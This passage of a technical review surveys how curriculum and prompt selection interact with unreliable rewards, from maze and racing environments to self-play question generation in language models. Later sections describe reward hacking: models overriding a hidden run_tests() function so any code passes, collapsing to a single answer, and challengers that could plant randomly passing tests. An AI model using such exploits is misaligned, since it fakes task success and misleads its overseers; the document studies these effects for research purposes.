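Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, because it predicts poorly when the robot sees little of its surroundings. Suppose success earns 1 and the value function predicts 0.6 everywhere because it doesn't distinguish between levels. MaxMC then gives 0.4 to every level the agent has ever solved and −0.6 to every level it has never solved. A level the agent solves 5% of the time gets the same score as one it always solves, although their true regrets are 0.95 and 0.

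Their alternative, sampling for learnability, does not use the value function. By default, the agent attempts 5,000 random levels, and the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p) form a pool. Half of each training batch comes from this pool and half from new random levels. After 50 updates, the pool is rebuilt from a new random sample. The method beat the earlier ones in four environments when Rutherford and colleagues compared agents on the solvable levels where each agent did worst. In the single-robot task, average success over all levels was about the same for every method, so the benefit there was greater reliability on difficult levels.

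They also tested a teacher that used 1 − p as its score and was restricted to solvable levels, which comes close to using true regret. It performed as well as sampling for learnability. This suggests that poor estimates of regret caused the earlier failures, and that regret itself was a sound target in this task. The same score did badly without the restriction because it favoured impossible levels.

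The formula p(1 − p) excludes impossible levels only because the simulator never reports a false success. With a verifier that accepts some wrong answers, impossible prompts can rank highly too. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks with pass-or-fail outcomes. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) extended it to other deterministic tasks by using the variance of returns, which many prompt selectors also measure. On a deterministic level with a correct reward, all of that variance comes from the agent's choices, but this isn't true for prompts when an imperfect judge does the scoring.

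### Regret that training cannot reduce

A teacher that chooses environments by regret can choose badly even when it computes regret exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The reward is 1 for finding the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. The student can do no better than guess, which gives an average reward of 0, so its regret is 1 on each maze. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so their regret is always below 1. A teacher that maximizes regret will therefore keep choosing the T-mazes, and the student will get almost no practice on mazes where it could improve.

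Another of their tests has 64 levers, one of them correct. The correct lever earns 1 and any other earns −1. The student can see the answer on some levels. On the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards are ten times larger. Random guessing on a hidden-answer level earns an average of 10 × (1 − 63)/64, or about −9.7, while an agent that knew the answer would earn 10. The regret is therefore about 19.7, and no training can reduce it. Regret on a visible-answer level can never exceed 2.

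Beukman and colleagues gave the teacher the exact regret, so there were no estimation errors. As expected, the teacher trained the student almost entirely on hidden-answer levels. The student then failed on the visible ones too, although it only had to pull the lever it was shown. In a robotics version, a simulated ant trained this way had an average return of −50, compared with 257 under their remedy, ReMiDi. ReMiDi first trains the student on the levels with the highest regret. It then excludes every level that the student can't tell apart from these, and repeats the process on the rest without changing what the student learned for the first set.

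Beukman and colleagues built these tests to produce the problem, which they note had not been major in earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that imprecise regret estimates make it less severe.

Choosing levels by p(1 − p) would not necessarily help, because a student that guesses at random in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, which gives the highest possible score. A language model could face a similar problem with ambiguous questions whose answer key records only one reading. If the policy picks each reading half the time, the prompt also gets the highest score, although the policy has nothing general to learn from it. Unlike the student in the maze, the policy could still memorize the recorded answer to that prompt.

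### A curriculum that changes the odds

Sometimes the best action depends on how common a hidden feature is. In *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) built a game in which an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and earns 3, while the banana is correct on 30% and earns 10. Always choosing the banana is best because it earns 3.0 on average, compared with 2.1 for the apple.

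The apple becomes the better choice if it is correct on more than 10/13 (77%) of levels. A teacher can cause this shift by selecting high-regret levels. In the experiment, the share of apple levels swung back and forth as the teacher responded to the agent's latest habit, and the agent did worse than one trained on random levels. Resampling the correct fruit at its true frequency fixed this, while the teacher still controlled the number of rooms.

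Resampling has a cost when rare conditions are worth practising. In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues hid black ice on a racing track. On average about 6% of the track had ice, which the driver couldn't see. Their correction, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and speed, then redraws the ice according to its true frequency and what the agent has observed so far. The agent trains on the outcome in this second simulator. The average returns on tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits were:

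| Training method | True frequency of ice | Ice on 40% of the track |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 581 | 95 |
| Regret-based selection | 543 | 43 |
| Selection with ice at its true frequency | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

The uncorrected teacher showed the agent too little ice, although a teacher that seeks out difficulty might be expected to show too much and make the agent overcautious. Jiang and colleagues think this is because ice-free tracks allow higher returns and therefore more regret. The difference between regret-based selection and random levels at the true frequency of ice could be chance, given standard errors of 21 and 23, but the gap to SAMPLR is more than three standard errors.

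This problem can also occur in language models, even if every reward is correct. Suppose most users who ask about football rules without naming a country mean soccer. If the policy's answers vary more when the intended game is American football, a selector will pick more of those prompts and could teach the policy to assume the less common meaning. SAMPLR's correction would be hard to apply here because it requires the true frequencies and a simulator that can return to any earlier state.

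### Agents that watch noise

Agents' attraction to randomness is an older problem. A curiosity-driven agent earns extra reward when it fails to predict what happens next, which encourages it to explore. But the prediction error from truly random events never goes away, however much the agent learns, so the agent can keep earning reward by returning to them.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents with and without curiosity in a nine-room maze where the only reward was for reaching a goal at the far end. Agents without curiosity never found the goal, while those with it typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. This slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training.

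*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) attributes the failure to confusing irreducible randomness with epistemic uncertainty. The first proposed remedy was to reward errors that shrink over time rather than large errors. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, and *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) pursues a version of it.

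Curiosity methods resemble the reward model problem more than the maze teachers do, because prediction error is part of the reward that trains the agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) therefore describes watching the noisy television as reward hacking. For a selector, the equivalent is a prompt on which the judge's scores fluctuate at random. But rewarding progress would not protect against an exploit, because measured reward rises quickly while a policy is learning one.

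### When one error corrupts both selection and training

In the maze and racing experiments, the teacher chose the wrong levels, but an agent that reached the goal still got the right reward. With a reward model, the same error can make a prompt more likely to be selected and then reward the wrong response to it. Supervised learning allows a direct test of these two effects together, because a wrong label can also affect both selection and training.

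Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, trained image classifiers by drawing a large batch of examples and keeping only the tenth with the highest scores. One common score is the loss, which is high when the model gives the recorded label a low probability. Another is the size of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the original labels with a version in which they had randomly changed 10% of them. The final accuracies were:

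| Selection method | Original labels | 10% of labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 87% | 85% |
| High loss | 90% | 28% |
| Large gradient | 61% | 23% |
| Large gradient, with reweighting | 89% | 84% |
| Reducible loss | 91% | 91% |

Under uniform training, the changed labels lowered the score by only 2 points. Selecting by high loss raised the score by 3 points with the original labels but caused a collapse with the changed ones, so the damage can't come from selection alone. A test of the harm claim needs this kind of control, and the result shows that the mechanism can be severe.

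The experiment's design partly explains the size of the effect, though. One example in ten had a wrong label and the method kept one example in ten, so mislabelled examples could fill almost an entire batch. A prompt selector that keeps half of its candidates can't concentrate rare errors as strongly. A misjudged prompt also usually gets some correct rewards, whereas a wrong label is wrong every time.

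Selecting by gradient size most closely resembles selecting by reward variance, since Baroian and Berger derived that the expected squared gradient is proportional to p(1 − p). It did badly even with the original labels, so label errors alone don't explain its failure. The reweighted version also picks these kinds of examples more often but gives them less weight in the update, which largely prevented the collapse.

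Reducible loss, Mindermann and colleagues' own method, subtracts the loss of a second model trained on separate data:

reducible loss = loss of the current model − loss of the second model

Suppose the current model gives the recorded labels of two photographs a probability of 5% each, for a loss of 3.0 on each. One photograph is mislabelled, and the second model also gives its label 5%, so the difference in loss is zero. The other is difficult but correctly labelled, and the second model gives its label 60%, for a loss of 0.5. The difference is 2.5, so only this photograph is worth training on. The method also worked on Clothing-1M, a set of over a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels from the web, where it reached 72% accuracy, compared with 70% for uniform training and 65% for selecting for high loss.

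This remedy works for random labelling mistakes because nobody can predict them from other data. But if annotators label every husky as a wolf, and the second model's data contain the same mistake, that model will learn to predict "wolf" too. Its loss on the huskies will be low, so their reducible loss will be high and the method will select them. A reward model that overrates bulleted lists makes this kind of systematic mistake, so a second reward model trained on the same preferences could share it.

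Mindermann and colleagues suggest investigating whether a separate, unbiased dataset could remove biases from the training set. Doing this for a reward model would require judgements that don't share its blind spots, and a method that uses them to select prompts.

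## What happens when a model writes its own training tasks?

A language model that writes its own mathematics questions has no simulator to check the answers, so training needs another way to determine which answers are right. If it relies on the model's own answers, the model's confusion about a question can both make that question look worth training on and cause it to be labeled with the wrong answer.

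### How R-Zero works

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) begins with two copies of one language model, a challenger that writes questions and a solver that answers them. Each round has three stages.

The challenger trains first, while the solver stays fixed. The solver answers each new question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. If s is the share of answers that match this label, the challenger's reward is

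1 − 2 × |s − ½|

The reward for a question is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.4 when eight of ten do, and 0 when all ten do. A penalty lowers the reward for questions worded like others in the same batch.

Next, the challenger writes 8,000 questions and the solver again answers each one ten times. R-Zero keeps a question if between three and seven answers match the most common one. The solver then trains on these questions with GRPO, using its most common answer to each as the pseudo-label. The challenger's prompt also calls for an answer with every question, but R-Zero doesn't use it as the label, and no stage of the loop uses an answer known to be correct.

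At first this works. After three rounds, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6 to 49.9. A solver trained on questions from an untrained challenger reached 45.0, so training the challenger to find even splits added 4.9 points. On three other models it added 1.5 to 1.8 points. The benchmarks have reference answers, so these are gains in true reward.

### When an even split makes the label unreliable

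*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes questions with two possible answers. On such a question, the majority of a large sample is wrong whenever the solver is right less than half the time. With nine sampled answers, the vote is right 99.9% of the time if the solver's true pass rate is 0.9, but only 73% of the time if it is 0.6. R-Zero gives the challenger its highest reward at a pass rate of 0.5, where the label is as likely to be wrong as right.

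Questions with many possible answers are safer. Suppose the solver is right half the time and its mistakes are split evenly among five wrong answers. Each wrong answer gets about a tenth of the votes, and the right one usually wins. The share s is about one half in both cases, although the label is reliable in one and worthless in the other. R-Zero uses only the size of the largest group of answers, so it cannot distinguish a hard question with scattered mistakes from an ambiguous question with two readings.

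*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that normalizing rewards within the group worsens the problem when agreement is weak. If a share f of rollouts matches the label, GRPO gives each of them an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.65 when f is 0.7 and 1.53 when f is 0.3. A wrong label with little support therefore strongly reinforces the few rollouts that match it. The paper proposes rewarding a majority answer only if the votes are sharply concentrated on it and it is well ahead of the runner-up. That rule conflicts with rewarding a challenger most when the votes are split.

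Huang and colleagues argue that their filter works as quality control, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or badly posed. Removing the filter lowered the mathematics average from 49.1 to 47.4 and the general reasoning average from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter also discards questions on which at least eight of ten answers agree, and these should have the most reliable labels. Only measurement can show whether the remaining questions have better or worse labels than the discarded ones.

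### Label accuracy over successive rounds

Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of three rounds and treated GPT-4o's answers as the truth. In a second analysis they used Gemini as the checker and sampled 500 questions from a later round. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisPlay*, applied the same challenger reward to questions about images, keeping those with agreement between 25% and 75%, and estimated label accuracy with ChatGLM-Flash. The shares of correct pseudo-labels were:

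| System and checker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, GPT-4o | 79% | 69% | 63% | not measured |
| R-Zero, Gemini | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |
| VisPlay, ChatGLM-Flash | 72% | 65% | 61% | not measured |

The two checks of R-Zero differ by 8 to 14 points, so the exact level is uncertain, but accuracy declines in all three rows. Harder questions explain part of the decline. The solver from round one answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly and 47% of the third round's, so the questions were getting harder. This would make the votes less accurate even if the challenger had no tendency to seek out labelling errors.

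Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, had human raters check the labels on 500 questions that models had generated from images. The raters found that 24% of the majority-vote labels and 18% of the model judge's labels were wrong.

It is less clear how much these errors harm training. He et al. report that VisPlay raised the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 30.6 to 47.3 in three rounds, although nearly half of that rise came from one yes/no hallucination benchmark. When Heakl et al. applied VisPlay to three newer models, the average over ten benchmarks changed by only +0.26, −0.23 and +0.21 points. They attribute these small changes to the challenger's reward, which favours the questions the solver is least sure about. Majority votes are least reliable on those questions.

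R-Zero's gains eventually reverse. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then dropped sharply, while a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Huang and colleagues doubt that label errors are the main cause, because the small model began to decline when 71% of its labels were still correct, while the larger one was still improving at 49%. They suggest that training only on self-generated data also reduces diversity and amplifies a model's existing biases.

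Their comparison rules out a single accuracy threshold at which training collapses, but wrong labels could still contribute to the collapse, since models of different sizes may tolerate different amounts of error. Overall accuracy also doesn't show whether the wrong answers share a pattern that the solver can learn, which Gupta and Joshi's survey found matters more than the error rate. Another result suggests that shared biases play a part. When a single model acted as both challenger and solver, label accuracy was only 63% in the first round and 33% in the third, and the solver's score fell from the second round on.

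### Which questions the filter keeps

Some of the challenger's questions have no right answer because they contradict themselves, leave out a condition or allow several readings. In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often R-Zero selects these questions. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero, sampled 200 questions from everything the challenger wrote in each round, and had GPT-5.6-Sol judge which were valid.

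The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five. Only 27.64% of the fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter were valid. The filter raised the ratio of invalid to valid questions from 1.53 (60.5 / 39.5) to 2.62 (72.36 / 27.64), so an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely to pass as a valid one.

Li and colleagues do not give the number of questions that passed. If these questions come from the same sample of 200, however, only one count fits the percentages, which is 34 valid questions out of 123:

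| Question | Kept | Dropped | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 34 | 45 | 43% |
| Invalid | 89 | 32 | 74% |

On these reconstructed counts, 58% of the dropped questions were valid, about 1.7 times the share among the kept ones. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is about 1.3 to 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

This is direct evidence for the reliability claim, since no answer to an invalid question deserves a reward. The most likely cause is the filter's upper limit on agreement. Once a solver has mastered a clear question, its answers tend to agree and the filter drops the question, whereas its answers to a contradictory question stay split. Li and colleagues describe a slightly looser filter than the original, with an upper limit of 80% instead of 70%, which should have kept some of the clear questions.

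The measurement depends on another model's judgement. GPT-5.6-Sol may reject valid questions because they are hard. Hard questions also split the solver's votes, so these mistakes could exaggerate the filter's preference for invalid questions. In a larger set drawn from R-Zero's training data, GPT-5.6-Sol named a specific fault in all but 7 of the 1,317 questions it rejected, though some of those faults may not be real. It most often named contradictions (29%), problems without a solution (27%) and ambiguity (24%).

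### Does repairing the questions help?

To test how invalid questions affect the solver, Li and colleagues built two training sets of 1,273 questions each. Both contained the same 766 valid questions. The original set also included 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol repaired for the second set while trying to preserve their subject and difficulty. The solver's final average on seven mathematics benchmarks was 46.54 after training on the original set and 49.91 after training on the repaired set.

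The untrained model scored 46.17, so training on a set with 40% invalid questions gave almost no benefit. Both sets started from the same selected questions, so the 3.4-point difference comes from the repairs, not the selection method. This comparison is close to the control needed to test the harm claim, which is a run with the same selection but more accurate rewards.

However, the test shows only that invalid questions do damage, not that filtering did more harm than good, because neither solver trained on an unselected sample of the challenger's questions. A much stronger model made the repairs, and it could also have improved the questions in other ways, such as by making them clearer or more varied.

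The solver's training questions also became less varied. The five most common types of exercise made up 17% of them in the first round and 69% by the fifth. R-Zero's repetition penalty did not detect this because it compares wording. It split the largest type into 22 clusters, each too small to be penalized much. McKenzie and colleagues warn about this kind of narrowing, and correct labels would not prevent it.

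### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Li and colleagues address both problems with R-Quest. Before self-play begins, the solver trains on questions that GPT-5.6-Sol has sorted into valid and invalid. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, and a penalty of 0.5 for rejecting a valid question.

During self-play, the solver first gives nine verdicts on each question from the challenger. If more than half reject the question, the challenger receives a negative reward, ½ − u, where u is the share of verdicts that reject it. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten times, and the challenger earns the smaller of s and 1 − s if the question also passes a novelty check. For this check, a frozen copy of the original model compares the question with eight others from the batch and rejects it if any of them poses essentially the same exercise.

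Over ten rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base, the two systems ended far apart:

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics average, best of the first five rounds | 49.10 | 51.64 |
| Mathematics average, round ten | 34.60 | 51.92 |
| Valid questions, round ten | 49.0% | 94.5% or more |
| Correct majority answers on valid questions, round ten | 2.1% | 54.7% |

By round ten, R-Zero's solver scored 11.6 points below the untrained model, and its votes had become almost useless even on valid questions. R-Quest without the validity check also collapsed in the late rounds. Without the novelty check, it declined less and stayed above the untrained model, which suggests that invalid questions did more harm over a long run than a lack of novelty.

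The figures for valid questions somewhat overstate R-Quest's performance, because the model that graded the questions also supplied the examples from which the solver learned to reject questions. The benchmark scores do not have this problem, but a tenth of the solver's training data in every round still came from the annotated set, which includes questions with carefully checked answers. Some of the stability may therefore come from a steady supply of correct labels.

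The solver also became strict. In round ten it rejected 86% of the invalid questions in a held-out set. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on valid and invalid questions, was 73%, which implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. Losing valid questions does less harm than training on invalid ones when the system can generate unlimited questions.

Comparing several solvers might distinguish hard questions from ambiguous ones without any annotated examples. A stronger solver should answer a hard but valid question more consistently than a weaker one, while both may be inconsistent on an ambiguous question. The challenger's reward could then depend on the difference between the solvers instead of on one solver's uncertainty. This would fail if the solvers shared a misconception, and Zhou's experiment with judges from three model families suggests that they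 often would. If two solvers each settled on a different reading of an ambiguous question, their disagreement would also look like that between a strong and a weak solver.

### Challengers that teach the solver nothing

In R-Zero, bad questions are an accident of the reward. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, consider what a capable challenger could do on purpose. In their system, one model first plants a bug in a real code repository and then, in a second role, tries to repair it. Running the tests decides whether a repair succeeds. If a share s of the repair attempts succeeds, the challenger earns

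1 − 1.8s, if some attempts succeed and some fail

−0.8, if all succeed or all fail

and −1 if the bug fails a set of consistency checks. With eight attempts per bug, the challenger does best when the solver repairs about a quarter of its bugs.

A challenger can reach that target without setting a real problem. If it may edit the tests, it can write one that passes at random a quarter of the time. Whatever the solver does, it then succeeds at exactly the rate that earns the challenger the most reward, and it has nothing to learn. This is the noisy television problem again, except that the challenger creates the noise itself. Requiring tests to give the same result every time doesn't prevent this, because a test can base its result on the text of the submitted code, which gives an arbitrary but repeatable result for each repair. Even if the challenger cannot edit the tests, it could hide a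 random failure in the program itself and scramble the code so thoroughly that the solver never finds it.

Wei and colleagues call their other strategy tunnel vision. It works even when every reward is correct, so checking the rewards for accuracy would not detect it. If the solver struggles with long multiplication, the challenger can keep adding digits to hold the solver's failure rate near the challenger's target. It can also chain together several problems of medium difficulty and adjust the length of the chain. The solver may learn a little at first, but it never trains on the range of tasks that its developers care about.

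These strategies come from theory, and a challenger that doesn't understand its own situation may never discover them. Wei and colleagues still recommend stopping a challenger's training before it fully optimizes its reward. They also advise basing its tasks on large and varied collections of real code or documents and keeping it close to its original instructions.

Wei and colleagues' experiments give another reason not to push the challenger harder. Self-play raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter coding model by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. But when they removed the solve rate from the challenger's reward and rewarded it only for passing the consistency checks, the results were almost the same. They suspect that the solve rate is too noisy for the challenger to learn much from. At a true solve rate of 0.2, all eight attempts fail 17% of the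 time, and a nearly ideal bug then gets a reward of −0.8. The instructions for making bugs had a clearer effect. A plain request for bugs produced trivial one-line changes, while telling the model to remove whole pieces of code or undo past changes gave better training.

So in this system, aiming for a particular difficulty helped little and did no visible harm. Unlike R-Zero, the system also had real repositories to work in and executable tests.

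### Tasks with anchored answers

Other systems still look for even splits but take the correct answer from outside the solver. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both challenger and solver. The challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question with an answer taken from the text. The solver must answer without seeing the passage.

The challenger's reward depends directly on the variance of the solver's results:

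exp(−(Var − 0.25)² / 0.02)

If four of eight answers are correct, the variance is 0.25 and the reward is 1. The reward falls to 0.82 with two correct answers, 0.37 with one and 0.04 with none. As in R-Zero, the reward is highest for an even split, but here an answer counts as correct only if it matches the one from the document, no matter how many other answers agree with it.

The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and general reasoning rose from 35.8 to 44.9, and three other models gained between 5.7 and 11.9 points. SPICE did better than ungrounded self-play on all four. The challenger also wrote harder questions as the solver improved. A solver frozen at step 200 passed 55% of the questions from that stage but only 35% of those from the end of training. The solver improved more slowly when Liu and colleagues kept the challenger fixed, and its gains were limited when they removed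 the documents.

Anchoring questions to documents reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them. SPICE counts any correctly formatted question as valid, so a question can enter training even if the challenger misread the answer from the passage. If the solver gives that same wrong answer half of the time, the question earns the full reward.

Heakl and colleagues use a stricter method to produce answers. A model first converts each image into a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart. Fixed programs then write a question from the record and compute its answer, while the model confirms each fact the program used, one at a time. The system keeps only questions that the solver gets right in some, but not all, of eight attempts, so it still selects for mixed rewards. Human raters found 94% of its answers correct, compared with 76% for majority voting. Three models gained 3.2, 2.3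 and 2.4 points across ten benchmarks, and the smallest model's gain grew to 3.8 points over three rounds. VisPlay had barely changed the average on the same models, but the two systems also ask different kinds of questions, so the answer labels may not account for all of the difference.

*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains models to answer questions about long documents, using a method between a vote and a computed answer. Correct answers can be worded in many ways, so a simple vote does not work. Instead, the challenger writes a reference answer from the documents, and the same model, in a third role as verifier, judges whether each of the solver's answers means the same. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers succeed. It loses 0.5 for a question that the solver can answer without the documents, which discourages questions that have little to do with them.

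An answer succeeds in SPELL if it contains the reference answer or if most of the verifier's judgements accept it. The second test allows correct paraphrases, but a wrong answer passes if either test mistakenly accepts it. For example, an answer could pass by listing several candidates, including the right one. Such errors would also affect the challenger's reward, which depends on how often answers succeed. Three base models still improved by 9 to 14 points on average with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

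*JURY-RL* (2026) takes a majority vote over the solver's answers and rewards the winning answer only if a formal proof checker verifies it. If the checker can't reach a verdict, giving every rollout zero would teach the solver nothing, so the method gives the unproven majority answer a negative reward and spreads rewards over the other answers to bring the total to zero. This stops an unproven consensus from reinforcing itself, but it also penalizes a correct majority answer whenever the proof attempt fails.

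An anchor such as running code does not guarantee better results in the short run. *Absolute Zero* checks its tasks this way, but in Huang and colleagues' comparison, R-Zero's mathematics average was 1.0 to 3.5 points higher on all four models. That comparison ended after three rounds, before R-Zero's decline. It also tested mathematics, which R-Zero practises directly and *Absolute Zero* practises only through programming tasks.

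### How far a majority vote resembles a reward model

A policy can overoptimize a vote just as it can a learned reward model. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compares the average reward from the vote with that from the true answers and treats a growing gap as reward hacking. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports such a gap in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose training reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to nearly every question, which was correct about 2.4% of the time. Random labelling errors would not have led it to one particular answer. The paper's remedy leaves the final answer's tokens out of the update, so that the vote cannot directly reinforce them. Accuracy then stayed close to that of training with true answers.

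On a single question, however, the vote either rewards every rollout correctly or pushes the solver the wrong way. Rad and colleagues' analysis uses a quantity J, which is one minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If the vote picks the right answer, J is 1. If it picks a wrong one, it rejects every correct rollout and accepts some wrong ones, so J is negative. For example, if four rollouts give the same wrong answer, three give the right answer and three are scattered among other wrong answers, the vote accepts four of the seven wrong rollouts and J is −0.57. A learned reward model, by contrast, can rank some pairs of responses to a prompt correctly and others incorrectly. A vote's errors can also grow during training because the solver casts the votes, whereas a frozen reward model's scores stay the same.

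The most important difference for prompt selection is that R-Zero uses the same set of answers to measure difficulty and to assign labels. Weak agreement among the answers makes a question more likely to be selected and, when the question has few plausible answers, directly makes its label less likely to be right. With a learned reward model, rewards that vary widely across answers can be either more or less reliable. The factor of 1.7 from R-Zero's filter is therefore not an estimate of how strongly a selector would favour a reward model's errors.

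## Does the choice of curriculum change when reward hacking begins?

R-Zero uses the same answers to select questions and to label them, so its results can't fully separate the effects of selection from those of bad labels. Coding environments with a known loophole allow a cleaner test, because researchers can keep the problems and the reward fixed, change only the order of the problems, and record which rollouts use the loophole.

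### A loophole in the tests

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained two small open models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, to solve LeetCode programming problems. They completed 325 training runs with 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order, learning rate, number of rollouts per prompt and similar settings, and generated more than 19 million rollouts.

In most of the runs, the prompt refers to a function called run_tests() that will evaluate the solution, but doesn't show the function. The model can therefore write its own run_tests() that accepts anything. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, plus another 3 if it passes either the real tests or the model's own, so cheating earns as many points as solving the problem. In a smaller set of 20 runs, the model could cheat by hard-coding the outputs of the examples in the prompt.

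Deng and colleagues classified every rollout as correct, hacking or other. They defined the onset of hacking as the first training step when at least half of the rollouts were hacking. A working solution still counts as hacking if the model added a run_tests() weaker than the real tests. Onset therefore measures how common the exploit has become, which can differ from how far true performance has fallen.

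The starting model's hacking rate did not determine the onset time. In one comparison, the policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the threshold. Onset times also varied considerably between runs of the same recipe, so Deng and colleagues tried to predict the distribution of onset times for each recipe.

### Simulating a training run

Their simulator, SimHack, replaces the language model with a table. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, hacking or other. At each step it takes the prompts that the recipe schedules, draws rollouts at random from these probabilities, and updates the table for all prompts, including those not in the batch. In simplified form, the update is

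new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

The factor α strengthens or weakens behaviours that a prompt already elicits, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the rollouts just drawn, weighted by their advantages as in GRPO. Each prompt has two sets of learned numbers, one for how strongly its rollouts affect other prompts and one for how strongly theirs affect it. An exploit rewarded on one problem can therefore become more likely on the others.

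Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with one random prompt order. They then used it to predict when reward hacking would begin in the 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes, using only rollouts generated by that model before training. On average, the predicted median onset was off by 11.3%. Predicting from five real runs of the same recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because onset varies so much from run to run.

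Both error figures are lower because they include a recipe with a lower learning rate, on which both methods had an error of exactly zero. This is probably because hacking never reached the threshold, so the onset defaulted to the last step. Without this recipe, the error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, so the simulator is still more accurate.

### Which orders delayed hacking?

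Deng and colleagues next used SimHack to screen prompt orders. They compared four baselines: a random order, the most hack-prone prompts first, the most hack-prone prompts last, and the easiest prompts first. They also designed several orders by hand to delay hacking, chose the four that looked best in simulation, and trained the real model with all eight orders. The simulated and real onsets of hacking had a rank correlation of 0.79.

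On average, hacking began 96.6% later with the four chosen orders than with the four baselines. That is a large effect for a change in order alone, but the gain over random order could be smaller, because the baseline average includes the easiest-first order, which led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives.

The chosen orders also raised clean accuracy, the share of rollouts that solve the problem without hacking, by 4.7% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to 20.9%). Deng and colleagues measured this before hacking began in each run, as if a developer had stopped training there. The chosen orders allowed almost twice as many steps before that point, so a gain of this size suggests that the extra steps taught the model little, and an order that slows the exploit may also slow legitimate learning.

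The four baselines sort prompts by how often the untrained model hacks or succeeds, and the order doesn't respond to the policy's progress. None of them selects prompts by reward variance or advantage. Deng and colleagues don't describe the four orders they designed. Their results therefore show that a curriculum can affect when hacking begins, but not whether a typical prompt selector would make it begin earlier or later.

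### Competition from honest solutions

Deng and colleagues suggest that starting with the easiest prompts concentrates the difficult ones late in training. Correct rollouts are rare on those prompts, so an exploit has little competition.

The GRPO formula shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a prompt gets 16 rollouts, all of which compile, and exactly one uses the exploit. If the prompt is hard and none of the other rollouts solves it, the exploit has an advantage of 3.87 and is the only behavior the update reinforces. If the prompt is easier and eight of the others solve it honestly, the exploit and each honest solution have an advantage of 0.88, so the update mostly reinforces honest work.

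A selector that favours high reward variance would at first choose the easier prompt, because nine of that prompt's 16 rollouts earn the full reward. It should therefore delay hacking if the exploit is still rare on all prompts. This protection weakens if the exploit spreads on hard prompts anyway. Once five of 16 rollouts on an otherwise unsolved prompt use the exploit, the reward variance there is almost as high as on the easier prompt, and the selector starts to choose the unsolved prompt, even though every rewarded rollout on it uses the exploit.

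An experiment by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, supports the idea that honest successes inhibit hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B in a similar environment, where the model could also overwrite the tests, and compared three training sets of equal size. The untrained model solved 20% of the problems in the hard set, 38% in the medium set and 49% in the easy set.

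Without monitoring, all ten runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with six of the ten on the easy set. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But hacking also began about 70 steps later on the easy set, a statistically significant delay, and the same pattern appeared when a monitor penalized suspected hacks. Even among runs that hacked, those on the easy set ended about 4 points better at solving problems once the loophole was closed. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps changed little, so easier problems seem to have prevented some hacking rather than just delaying it.

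The easy set's solve rate of 49% is close to the pass rate that many selectors aim for. A selector that could measure the honest pass rate would make a pool like the hard set more like the easy set, and this experiment suggests that hacking would then become less common. In practice, selectors measure a pass rate that includes successful hacks. Wong and colleagues also added new, easier problems, whereas a selector chooses from existing ones.

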